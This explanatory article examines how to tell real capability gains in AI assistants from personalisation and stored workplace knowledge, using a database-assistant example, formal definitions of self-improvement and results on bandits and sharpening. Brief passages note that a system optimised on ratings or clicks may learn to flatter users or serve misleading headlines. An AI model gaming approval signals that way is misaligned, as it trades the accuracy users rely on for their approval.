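# What counts as self-improvement in AI systems, and how to tell capability gains from personalisation

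## What changes when an AI system adapts to use

Today's widely used AI assistants combine a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, with ordinary software that passes text to the model and acts on its output. Many of them change as people use them. Some keep notes about earlier work or build a profile of each user. Others run on a model that its developer retrains from time to time on users' clicks, ratings and corrections. Companies tend to call all of this learning, and the product may well give better answers as a result, but the changes differ in which users and tasks they help. A capability gain would also help a new user with a new task. Personalisation fits the system to one person's preferences, facts or habits and doesn't help anyone else. Environment-specific knowledge falls between the two, and consists of facts about one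 workplace, codebase or database that help only there.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant connected to the company's database how many verified reviews came in last week. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, the software runs it, and the model puts the result into a sentence. In the first week the assistant often picks the wrong table. A month later it gets more answers right, and gets them faster. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a similar tool for OpenAI's own staff. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling on other programs as it goes. This one searches some 70,000 datasets, many of them hard to tell apart. Xu, Suresh and Tang write that, with its stored memory, the agent "improves with every turn". The kind of improvement depends on which part of the system has changed.

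### The parts of an assistant

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the lasting parts of an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold around it. The pair excludes the agent's working state during a task, because the system normally discards that state when the task ends.

The weights are the numbers in a model that determine how it responds, and changing them takes more training. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with correct SQL, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the desired outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't need correct examples. The model makes attempts, a scoring rule or a person rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score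 can depend on whether a query returns the right rows, or on a user's thumbs-up.

Developers usually decide when a model's weights are updated. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes a traditional arrangement in which human engineers curate the data and schedule the updates. Customers mostly share one set of weights, so an update affects all of them, and all their tasks, at once, and lasts until the next update. Training spreads each lesson over a great many weights, so developers can't simply delete one, and the practical remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the whole model. A company that rents its model can do that only while the vendor keeps the copy. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and keeps the previous major version available until a retirement date. Standard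 deployments that have opted out of automatic upgrades stop working when their version retires.

The scaffold consists of the instructions, memory, tools and control code around the model that shape its behaviour. Instructions are text that the software gives the model with every question, such as "report revenue in dollars". Memory holds notes, past queries and user profiles. Tools are programs the model can call, here the one that runs SQL. The control code determines which notes to fetch, how often to retry a failed query and when to stop.

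Users, engineers and the model itself can all change the scaffold. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a manual page for the programming assistant Claude Code, describes files of instructions that the user writes and files of notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. The software loads both at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes. Anthropic warns that the model treats all of this text as context, not as enforced settings. Engineers have mostly kept control of the tools and control code, but in *Self-Harness*, Hu (2026) had an agent revise its own scaffold while the model stayed the same.

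A change to the scaffold lasts until someone edits or removes it, which is often easy. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* points out that teams building on another company's model own this layer and can change, test and roll it back far more easily than the model itself. Removal is more complicated in consumer products. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, removing a remembered fact means deleting the saved memory, the chat where the user first shared it, and any copy in a file or connected app. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

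The context is the text the model works with at a given moment: the question, the instructions, any notes the control code has fetched, and the query results so far. Every message from the user and every result from a tool adds to it. A model can pick up a fact or a pattern from its context and use it immediately, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. If a query fails because the table has no column called "verified", and the model then looks at the table and finds one called "vrf", its next query will probably use the right name. The context is lost when the session ends, so opening a new session undoes whatever the model picked up in the old one.

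Lasting adaptation without retraining therefore works by copying. The assistant saves a line to memory ("verified status is in the column vrf"), and next week the control code puts that line into a fresh context, where in-context learning does the rest. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through linked assignments, covers this route and retraining with one formula:

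(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, s is what the system stores outside the weights, e is the experience it can learn from, and U is the procedure that turns experience into an update. If the weights are frozen, θ′ equals θ and only s changes.

### Continual learning, forgetting and recommenders

Continual learning is the attempt to improve over a sequence of experiences while keeping useful earlier abilities. Keeping those abilities has proved hard. Research in 1989 showed that a neural network trained on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned before, because old and new learning share the same weights. A severe loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have since tried mixing old examples into the new training, limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, and training a small set of additional weights while leaving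 the main model unchanged.

Stored notes avoid that problem but have others. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* found that after developers added more tools, skills or helper agents, agents could fail at tasks they had previously solved, even though their weights had not changed. Notes also go out of date. If the company renames its tables, the assistant's most useful notes will mislead it.

Recommender systems adapted to use long before chat assistants did. To choose which videos, products or posts to show, a recommender estimates how likely each user is to click on, buy or spend a long time viewing each item, then shows the items with the highest estimates. The operator logs what people do next and retrains the system on the logs. Retraining a shared system on signals from its users is usage-driven tuning. It happens alongside personalisation, in which one person's history shapes what that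 person sees. A click is an approval signal, which is evidence that someone liked or accepted an output, but people can approve of outputs that are wrong. In the database example, an employee may approve of a tidy chart whose figures count every order twice.

### Why the database assistant might do better after a month

At least seven things could explain the improvement, and several may be true together.

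| Possible reason | What has changed | Would a colleague benefit? | Would another company benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has the table names on file | Notes in the scaffold | Yes, with access to the notes | No |
| It has this user's preferences on file | A profile in the scaffold | No | No |
| It has become better at querying any database | The weights, or general advice in the notes | Yes | Yes, with the same weights or notes |
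| The vendor swapped in a stronger model | The weights | Yes | Yes, if it uses the same model |
| The questions got easier | The work | No | No |
| The user learned to ask | The user | Only by learning the same | No |
| The score is noisy | Nothing | No | No |

Real databases are full of odd conventions. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test built around a database that imitates them: product reviews sit in a table called g2_reviews, "vrf" marks verified status, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but dollars for other groups of goods. An agent that has learned these conventions needs fewer exploratory queries for its next question. OpenAI's data agent had similar trouble with one internal experiment, whose data it could filter correctly only by matching an exact string, and a saved memory fixed the problem. Xu and colleagues, who built the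 agent, also report a question that took it 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory, whereas without memory it was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. This is a single example that they chose themselves, but it is easy to believe, because knowing where the right table is saves a long search.

A stored preference may help only one user. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives the example of a user asking what to buy for an underwater camera flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, but with memory it names a part that fits the user's own camera and housing. The second answer is much more useful to that user but could mislead anyone with another camera. Similarly, the database assistant might remember that one analyst likes weekly totals and wants test accounts left out. The request about test accounts is hard to classify as a preference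 or a fact about the company, because leaving them out may be correct for everybody. OpenAI's data agent has separate global and personal memories, so someone has to decide where each correction belongs.

The assistant may instead have picked up habits that would help with any database, such as checking a column's format before adding it up, or counting rows after joining two tables to catch duplicates. Only a test on an unfamiliar database would show this, and there is some reason to doubt it. *From Test-Time Scaling to Reusable Memory* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the benefit of stored queries came from facts about the particular database. New habits in the weights are even less likely for many business customers, because OpenAI does not train its models on content from its business workspaces by default.

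A stronger model would also produce better habits, even if the month of use had contributed nothing. Customers can easily miss a change of model. Microsoft gives the example of a gpt-4o deployment that updates automatically from the August 2024 version to the November 2024 version while keeping the same name.

In the last three rows of the table, the assistant itself does not change. Workloads shift over time. Anthropic (2026), in an *Economic Index* report on the use of its assistant Claude, found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in three months while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Employees at a company may start with problems nobody there could solve and later make mostly routine requests, some of them exact repeats that a stored query can answer. Testing with a fixed set of questions helps avoid mistaking such shifts for improvement in the assistant. OpenAI's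 data team keeps such a set, with a hand-written correct query for each question.

Users change as well. In the same report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, and about 4 points higher after adjustment for task, model, country and type of use. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but also notes that early adopters may differ from later ones and that people who got poor results may have left. The figures also call for caution because Claude judged which conversations had succeeded.

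Suppose the assistant answers 30 of 50 questions correctly in the first month and 34 of 50 in the second, a rise from 60% to 68%. If each answer is an independent draw, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the 8-point rise could easily be noise. The same problem arises in research, where *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) reports that the typical margin between rival methods for improving agents is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method.

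### Why the answer matters

A company paying for the assistant needs to know what it would lose by changing vendors. Notes about table names may be valuable, and the company should ask whether it can export them. If the improvement came from a new model, competitors who rent that model have the same advantage. If it came from staff learning how to ask, a training course for new employees might achieve more than a costlier memory feature. The notes also contain names and values from the database, and Wang and colleagues warn that a system that fetches notes across customers could leak one customer's data to another.

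Researchers can't work out which component to improve by comparing a single score before and after adaptation. *Continual Learning Exam* makes the related criticism that most agent benchmarks present and score each task separately, so they measure how well an agent performs but not whether experience improved it. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) finds that gains from changes to the scaffold transfer inconsistently, so a real gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee gains elsewhere.

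Whether use makes an AI system more capable or only personalises it matters to people trying to judge how fast AI is advancing. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". If everyday use made assistants more capable in general, and more capable assistants were better at producing the next improvement, wide deployment could itself speed up progress. Assistants that only stored each company's table names in a private file would have no such effect, even across a thousand companies. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) cautions that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. Gradient Flow likewise distinguishes a system that does better next time from one that improves the process by which it improves.

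## Definitions of self-improvement and the tests they imply

"Self-improvement" has no settled meaning in AI. The Axios article *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* describes models that keep learning after release and gives "recursive self-improvement" as the technical name for this. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, an OpenAI policy statement from September 2026, uses "self-improvement loop" to mean automated researchers building better AI. A database assistant that saves a table name would roughly fit the Axios usage but has almost nothing to do with OpenAI's.

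### Learning as a rising score

Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* defines a program as learning from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T, as measured by P, improves with E. The person applying the definition chooses E, T and P.

Consider an assistant that answers employees' questions about one company's database. Let the tasks T be those questions, the performance measure P be the share of correct answers, and the experience E be a month of use. If the assistant's notes help it find the right tables more often, and so answer more questions correctly, it has learned. A recommender meets the definition just as easily, with T as choosing videos, P as the share that people click on, and E as the log of past clicks. But if T becomes questions about any company's database, the assistant may show no learning after the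 same month. If P becomes the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, the assistant can learn without becoming more accurate.

Mitchell's definition also does not specify how long the improvement must last or whether the program or its engineers must produce it. This suits a textbook that covers everything from checkers programs to self-driving cars, but it means nearly any system retrained on fresh data qualifies.

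### A lasting change through the agent's own activity

Ren and colleagues set a narrower condition. If Aₜ is the agent's weights and scaffold (θₜ, Σₜ) at step t, self-improvement is an update of this form:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁:ₜ, E(πₜ; Σₜ, Cₜ))

C is the context the agent works in, such as a set of tasks or a stream of messages from users. The policy π is how the agent behaves, given its weights and scaffold. E is the agent's execution, which produces a signal (a record of what worked, a critique or a proposed edit). U is the rule that turns this signal into new weights or a new scaffold, and it can use earlier versions of the agent (A₁:ₜ) in case a change needs undoing.

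The database assistant meets this definition. When it repairs a failed query and saves a line about the column "vrf", next week's agent has a different Σ. If it saved nothing, only its working state would have changed, which doesn't count as self-improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robots that run stored skills, also excludes ordinary retrying.

Nothing in the formula requires performance to rise. Suppose the assistant looks at a few toys, saves the note "prices are in dollars", and from then on overstates every electronics price a hundredfold, because the database keeps those in cents. The agent's own activity has made a lasting change to its scaffold, so the update has the right form, and the assistant is worse. Ren and colleagues do write of "accumulated capability gains" in their summary, but a score enters the mathematics only in their chapter on evaluation:

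mₜ = the average of Φ(x, τ) over tasks x drawn from D

Here τ is the agent's attempt at task x, Φ is whatever scores the attempt, and D is a collection of held-out tasks, which played no part in the adaptation. Adding the condition mₜ₊₁ > mₜ would turn this description of change into a definition of improvement. Whether an agent meets that condition depends heavily on D, because saved table names will raise m on new questions from the same company but not on questions from other companies.

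It is also hard to say where an agent's own activity ends. If the assistant writes "vrf marks verified status" after a user corrects it, the update counts as self-improvement. If an analyst types the same line into the instructions file, the assistant behaves the same afterwards, but the analyst did the work. The distinction is less clear when a vendor retrains the model on logs of the assistant's conversations. Ren and colleagues allow an outside procedure to adjust the weights so long as the agent's behaviour supplies the data, which would admit much usage-driven tuning. But they also write that relying on human oversight "fundamentally compromises" the self in self-improvement, and they ask researchers to state how much people contributed. That is probably the best anyone can do, since most deployed systems combine human work with the agent's own.

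These pieces can be combined to define self-improvement as a lasting gain in capability produced through the system's own activity. Capability here means what a system can reliably do on tasks of a stated kind, measured on tasks and for users that are new to it. Neither Mitchell nor Ren and colleagues require testing with new users, but without that requirement, a system that had only stored more information about its existing customers could be mistaken for one that had improved generally.

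### What improves, and who checks

A July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, uses a looser definition. A system improves itself if it helps produce a better version of itself "or of its own outputs", where some evaluator decides what is better. An assistant that repairs a failed query and then forgets it would qualify.

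The survey sorts papers by what the system improves. The largest group, with 393 papers, covers behaviour during deployment, including notes and other changes to the scaffold. Another 340 cover training on data or rewards that the system generates, 318 cover the evaluator itself, and 139 cover AI systems that carry out AI research. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. A second axis records how much people are involved. They may review each change, audit the results of an automatic check, or take no part, which makes the system a closed loop. For example, the database assistant's memory runs as a closed loop if nobody reads the notes it saves. The data team is auditing if it runs a fixed set of questions before each release.

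This grid helps identify what kind of system a paper describes, but it doesn't show whether the system got better or distinguish helping one user from helping everyone. The 1,250-paper survey rightly treats the evaluator as essential, because two evaluators can disagree about the same change. It cites a study of literary translation, covering nine language models and seven language pairs, in which revising a draft mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently, so a reader who judged only the English might have seen steady improvement.

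The survey also separates bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or methods of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind. Testing a database assistant against hand-written correct queries also studies the bounded kind.

### Improving the improver

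On the strictest view, a system improves itself only if it becomes better at designing machines, which is the kind of gain I. J. Good's intelligence explosion needs. Schmidhuber (2003) gave this idea a precise form in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with code for its task and a proof searcher, which is given axioms about the hardware, the program, the rewards and whatever is known of the environment. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite to the code now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a proven rewrite also has a higher expected reward than waiting.

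A Gödel machine has to pass over every helpful change whose value it can't prove with the time and axioms it has. Builders of agents today test changes on sample tasks instead of proving that they help.

Schmidhuber's contrast with ordinary learning programs applies to the database assistant. Those programs improve how they act but cannot change their learning procedure, which is "hardwired". The assistant's notes change every week, but the code that decides when to write a note and what to put in it stays the same. By this standard, a year of excellent notes would not make the assistant a recursive self-improver. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a company position paper without experiments, draws a similar boundary. It counts improvement as recursive when the accepted changes alter the procedure that generates later changes, so repeating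 a fixed prompt such as "reflect on your mistakes" doesn't qualify.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that a system can edit its improver without making it more effective, and they describe a "swap test" to check whether the edited version is better. For the database assistant, a tester would give one copy of a blank assistant the original rules for writing notes and another copy the revised rules. Both copies would work through the same questions at a new company with the same computing budget. The tester would then freeze both sets of notes and compare them on fresh questions.

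The old and new improvers must be compared from the same starting state. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example in which any improver gains 0.1 from a poor state and 0.8 from a rich one. If the old improver starts from the poor state and the new one from the rich state, the new one looks better by 0.7 even though the choice of improver makes no difference. An assistant that has just found the company's data dictionary is in a rich state, and would learn quickly under almost any rules. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the same warning about robots, whose successors may score higher because of accumulated experience or a stronger starting system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the revised improver must produce a positive gain of its own, since it could otherwise score better than the old one just by doing less damage.

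Few researchers run the swap test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant and found 90 that apply it to their own systems. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported a related comparison, but only 4 started the earlier and later procedures from identical conditions and gave them matched budgets.

### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

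AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill is "merely the output" of that process. A system with unlimited experience or built-in knowledge can score highly on any number of tasks while hardly generalising at all.

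A database assistant's score at one company measures its skill. The number of questions it needs to reach the same score at the next company measures its efficiency. If it needs 300 questions at the first company and 300 at every later one, its skill has risen repeatedly but its efficiency hasn't changed. If the number falls to 150, and the later databases are no easier or more familiar, it has become a better learner. Chollet's measure would rate a system highly if it learned efficiently from the day of release, even if it never became a better learner.

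Chollet offers the definition as one of many possible definitions, and others have criticised it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we intuitively mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) focuses more on measurement. Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. A good score might show little more than aptitude for that class of puzzle. The same worry applies to any test of an assistant, since one that adapts quickly to another shop's database may be no quicker with a hospital's.

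### What companies and regulators mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines "AI Self-improvement" as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that increases its own capability. It sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a superhuman research agent or by a generational advance, such as that from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

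This definition does not depend on whether the model changes with use. A frozen model that wrote excellent training code could cross the High threshold, while an assistant that remembered every customer perfectly might contribute nothing. An internal data agent would matter only to the extent that it sped up research.

The Critical threshold is hard to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a blog post, objects that OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement and no way to compare one release with another. The o1-to-o3 example helps somewhat, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a later pair of models differs by as much. The post proposes halting development when the evaluator METR finds that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two months. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework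 its foundation, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it.

Government definitions focus on whether a system changes after release and mostly don't address whether it improves. The OECD, whose definition of an AI system many governments have borrowed, says that systems differ in how autonomous and adaptive they are after deployment. Its explanatory memorandum gives as examples speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice and a personalised music recommender, so pure personalisation counts as adaptiveness. The EU AI Act says an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, a change that affects compliance can require a new assessment unless the provider planned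 it and documented it in the original assessment.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration applies a similar idea to medical devices. Manufacturers can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended modifications, how they will develop and test them, and the benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Under the agency's guidance, manufacturers should also say whether a change will reach every device or only certain sites or patients. This distinction is close to the one between a capability gain and a local fit, and few definitions from AI research make it. But regulators use it to judge safety, and a device that adapts to a single hospital's scanners can become safer without becoming more capable anywhere else.

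### Six tests

The disagreements between these definitions come down to six questions, which a tester can put to any adapting system.

| Question | How to test the database assistant | Who requires a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change last? | Ask again in a fresh session | Ren and colleagues |
| Did the system's own activity cause it? | Trace the update to the assistant, a user, an engineer or the vendor | Ren and colleagues, with room for human help |
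| Does it help on held-out tasks? | Ask new questions with the memory frozen | Yang, before accepting any change |
| Does it help other users? | Give the same stored state to someone elsewhere | Mitchell, only if the chosen tasks include other users |
| Does the gain vanish when the update is removed? | Run the same questions with the memory switched off | None of the definitions |
| Does later learning get faster? | Run a swap test | Good, in effect |

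*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes the usual held-out test, in which a system learns on training tasks and is then tested on new ones with further updates disabled. The kind of transfer this measures depends on how the new tasks relate to the training tasks. For example, the test can use new questions about the same tables to check whether the system's notes are useful, or new databases to check whether its habits are.

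Without held-out tasks, which play no part in selecting changes, a system can appear to improve through luck alone. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect for a system that proposes 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, the system will accept about four useless changes on average, and its reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error, or roughly 17 points for an assistant that answers 60% of 50 questions correctly. The expected gain on fresh questions is zero. Only about 60% of the 90 papers in their census reported a test on held-out tasks, and the figure was 45% in a random sample that a person coded independently.

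Removing the update tests whether it caused the gain. If the score falls back when the memory is off, the memory was responsible, and if it stays up, the gain came from something else, such as a new model. Removal doesn't show how widely a gain applies, because the gain would disappear whether it came from a note about one column or a general rule for checking duplicates.

### A worked example with two users

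In a hypothetical example, a database assistant starts with an empty memory and answers 40% of user A's questions correctly. After a month with A, it answers 62% of A's new questions correctly. Testers then empty the memory of a copy and ask it the same new questions. It scores 40% again, so the memory accounts for the 22-point gain.

They also give A's stored state to an assistant working for user B, who has a similar job at another company with a different database. That assistant scores 40 with an empty memory and 46 with A's stored state. Six of the 22 points therefore appear to be shared, and the other 16 are local to A.

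Those 16 points could come from A's preferences or from facts about A's workplace. To separate these two sources, the testers need someone who shares A's databases but not A's habits. Suppose C, a colleague who has never used the assistant, scores 40 without A's stored state and 57 with it.

| User | Memory empty | With the memory from A's month | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| B, at another company | 40 | 46 | 6 |
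| C, A's colleague | 40 | 57 | 17 |

C gains 17 points. If 6 of these are the gain shared with B, the other 11 come from environment-specific knowledge, such as what "vrf" means. The 5 points that A gains beyond C's 17 are then personalisation. This assumes that an answer is marked correct only if it gives what the user wanted, such as weekly totals for A. If the testers checked only whether the query returned the right rows, most preferences would not affect the score.

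The subtraction also assumes that the questions are equally hard for all three users and that the general lessons are equally useful to them. Suppose the assistant has learned to check for duplicate rows. If A's database has many duplicates and B's has few, that habit might add 10 points to A's score and 6 to B's, so only 12 of A's points would really be local. The model, tools and computing budget must also be the same in every run, and the assistant must not add to its memory during the test.

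B's 6-point gain is also a net figure. The assistant could gain 9 points from a good habit it learned from A's notes and lose 3 by looking for tables that B doesn't have. The testers could check for this by deleting every company name, table name and personal preference from the notes before giving them to B.

With 500 questions for each score, and treating all the answers as independent, the 6-point gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 0 to 12. The estimate of 16 local points is noisier, with a standard error of about 4.4, because it combines four scores. Running the same questions with the memory on and off usually reduces the noise, but more questions can't make up for having only one user B. A second outsider might gain nothing, or 15 points, so a claim about users in general needs many outsiders.

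### Do gains held only in memory count?

Some people would say that none of the 22 points show self-improvement, because the model itself hasn't changed. Gradient Flow argues that better prompts and workflows help a model use abilities it already has, but can't give it new ones. On this view, the month of use was elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already had. A copy of the model without its notes would still score the original 40%.

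Ren and colleagues include memory in the agent, so under their definition a lasting change to memory can count as self-improvement. People use the whole system, after all, and the SQL tool is also outside the weights. The fact that someone could delete the notes doesn't settle much, since a developer can also undo retraining. Stored material can even be more portable than weights. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes a design in which one system writes and refines a package of skills, and other systems that didn't help write it then run the frozen package.

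Part of the disagreement is over what "ability" means. A model may be able to follow a method that it would rarely have found for itself. If, after 200 failed attempts, an agent finds a reliable way to reconcile two kinds of sales records and stores it as working code, the system can then do a job it couldn't do before, even though the model could always run code. The system seems to have improved without any improvement in the model's weights.

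To test for elicitation, a person writes a short instruction, such as "check for duplicate rows after every join", and gives it to an assistant with no memory. If the score rises as much as it did after the month of use, the assistant with memory has found a good instruction that anyone could have written. That is still worth having, but it is little evidence of how far the system could improve. If the best instructions people can write raise the score much less than the stored notes do, elicitation is a weaker explanation for the gain.

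On balance, gains stored in memory should count as gains in the system's capability when they help with new tasks and new users. B's 6-point gain may qualify. The table names don't, because they helped only A and C, and they still wouldn't if the vendor had trained them into the weights. But the weights are what matter for forecasting what the next model will do, so a gain that exists only in one customer's files should have little effect on the forecast.

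### Is personalisation itself a skill?

User A's preference for weekly totals doesn't help user B. But an assistant might also get better at working out what any new user wants. It might learn that an analyst who corrects the date range twice probably has a standard reporting period, and that it should ask about it. Does that count as personalisation or capability?

The case for calling it personalisation is that the benefit is always a better fit to someone. The assistant doesn't get better at writing SQL or understanding databases, and if it is judged by users' ratings, it may only have become more agreeable. A system that is good at guessing what people want to hear would get high ratings and might give them worse answers.

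Inferring preferences is itself a task that an assistant can get better at. A tailor learns each customer's measurements, which are useless for the next customer, but also becomes quicker and more accurate at measuring. If an assistant that has served A needs fewer corrections to learn what B wants, B benefits even if the two share no preferences. In Chollet's terms, the assistant has become more efficient at acquiring the skill of serving a new person. This would also meet part of the strict standard associated with Good and Schmidhuber, because the assistant now learns faster, though only about users.

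The second argument is stronger, provided the test can separate inference from good defaults. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant needed 20 corrections to learn a new user's preferences before its month with A and now needs 8. Testers would first delete everything it had stored about A. They would then include users with unusual tastes, because an assistant that had merely learned that most people like short answers would do well with most newcomers but badly with these users. They would also score the answers' accuracy separately from their fit. If the assistant still needed only 8 corrections and its answers were as accurate as before, it would have gained a capability at the stated task of learning users' preferences, though its profile of A would still be personalisation.

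## What theory says a system can gain from users and from its own output

Adaptive systems can learn from what users do and say, and from their own output. Theorists have proved limits on how much a system can gain from each, which help show where an improvement could have come from. Most of these results concern idealised learners, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusions.

### Choosing the right option for each user

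The contextual bandit is the standard model of a system that learns which option suits which user. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as who is asking, chooses one of several actions and receives a reward. It never sees the rewards the other actions would have produced, so it sometimes has to try actions that look worse.

The designer gives the learner a fixed set of policies, which are rules that assign an action to each context. Regret is how much more reward the learner would have earned by following the best policy in that set from the start.

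Suppose a database assistant can reply with a chart or a table, and half its questions come from managers and half from analysts. Managers like 80% of charts and 40% of tables, while analysts like 30% of charts and 70% of tables. Of the four possible policies, always sending charts and always sending tables each please users 55% of the time. Sending charts to managers and tables to analysts pleases users 75% of the time, and doing the reverse pleases them 35% of the time.

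The assistant picks formats at random for the first 200 questions. Its approval rate on those questions is 20 points below the best policy's, so it gets about 40 fewer likes. By then it has around 50 ratings for each combination of user and format, which is almost certainly enough to identify the best policy. If it follows that policy from then on, its regret stays at about 40 likes, or less than half a point per question over 10,000 questions. Its approval rate has risen from 55% to nearly 75%, although all four policies were available on the first day. It can't go above 75%, even if everyone would prefer a one-line answer, because no policy in the set sends one.

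In symbols, let V(π) be the average reward of policy π, π* the best policy in the set and πₜ the policy the learner uses in round t. Regret after T rounds is:

Regret(T) = the sum of V(π*) − V(πₜ) over t = 1 to T

Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a bound on expected regret of order √(K T log|Π|), where K is the number of actions, T the number of rounds and |Π| the number of policies. The bound per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of |Π|, having a million policies instead of four raises it only about threefold.

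The learner doesn't need a correct model of what users like, as *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) also states. But the contexts must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a recommender that drives some users away breaks that assumption. The best policy in a richer set of policies may perform better, as *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes, but in that framework the designer chooses the set. The reward is also whatever the operator logs, so if the operator logs clicks, a system can reach near-zero regret by learning which misleading headlines each user will click.

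Language models fit the same framework. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) treats the user's prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. The possible actions then include every text up to some length, even proofs that nobody has written yet. So the fixed set of actions hardly limits the model, and the practical limit is how likely it is to produce the good ones.

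### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a model training on its own answers, with nobody marking them, can't create information it doesn't already have. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model could still get better, because it may hold knowledge that ordinary generation fails to reach.

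Suppose a model starts its answer with "Add" 60% of the time and "Join" 40% of the time. After "Add" it chooses evenly among three endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After "Join" it always gives the same ending, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely word at each step, called greedy decoding, produces an "Add" answer, although the "Join" answer is twice as likely as any other. Finding the most likely response is generally hard, but computing the probability of a given response is easy, so the model can score answers that it rarely finds.

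Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards responses the model itself rates highly. In their main theorems, the rating is the log-probability the original model gives to the whole response. The simplest method samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes the model on those. Once the highest-rated response has a probability above one half, greedy decoding is guaranteed to find it.

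The method can only keep a response that turns up in the samples. If y*(x) is the likeliest response to prompt x, the coverage coefficient is:

C = the average over prompts x of 1 / π(y*(x) | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x. If the best response has a probability of 1 in 20 on every prompt, C is 20. If it has 1 in 20 on half the prompts and 1 in 10,000 on the rest, C is about 5,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. The simple method comes close to this minimum, provided that the class of models it trains can represent the selected responses.

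The paper also proves that deliberately exploring unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C if the class of models has enough structure. In its example, the probabilities depend on d known features of the response, and the number of samples grows with d rather than with C. The target is still the response to which the original model assigns the highest probability.

Sharpening makes a model favour the response it already gives most often, which may be wrong. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On another, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Complete sharpening raises accuracy on the first question to 100% but lowers it to zero on the second, so average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%.

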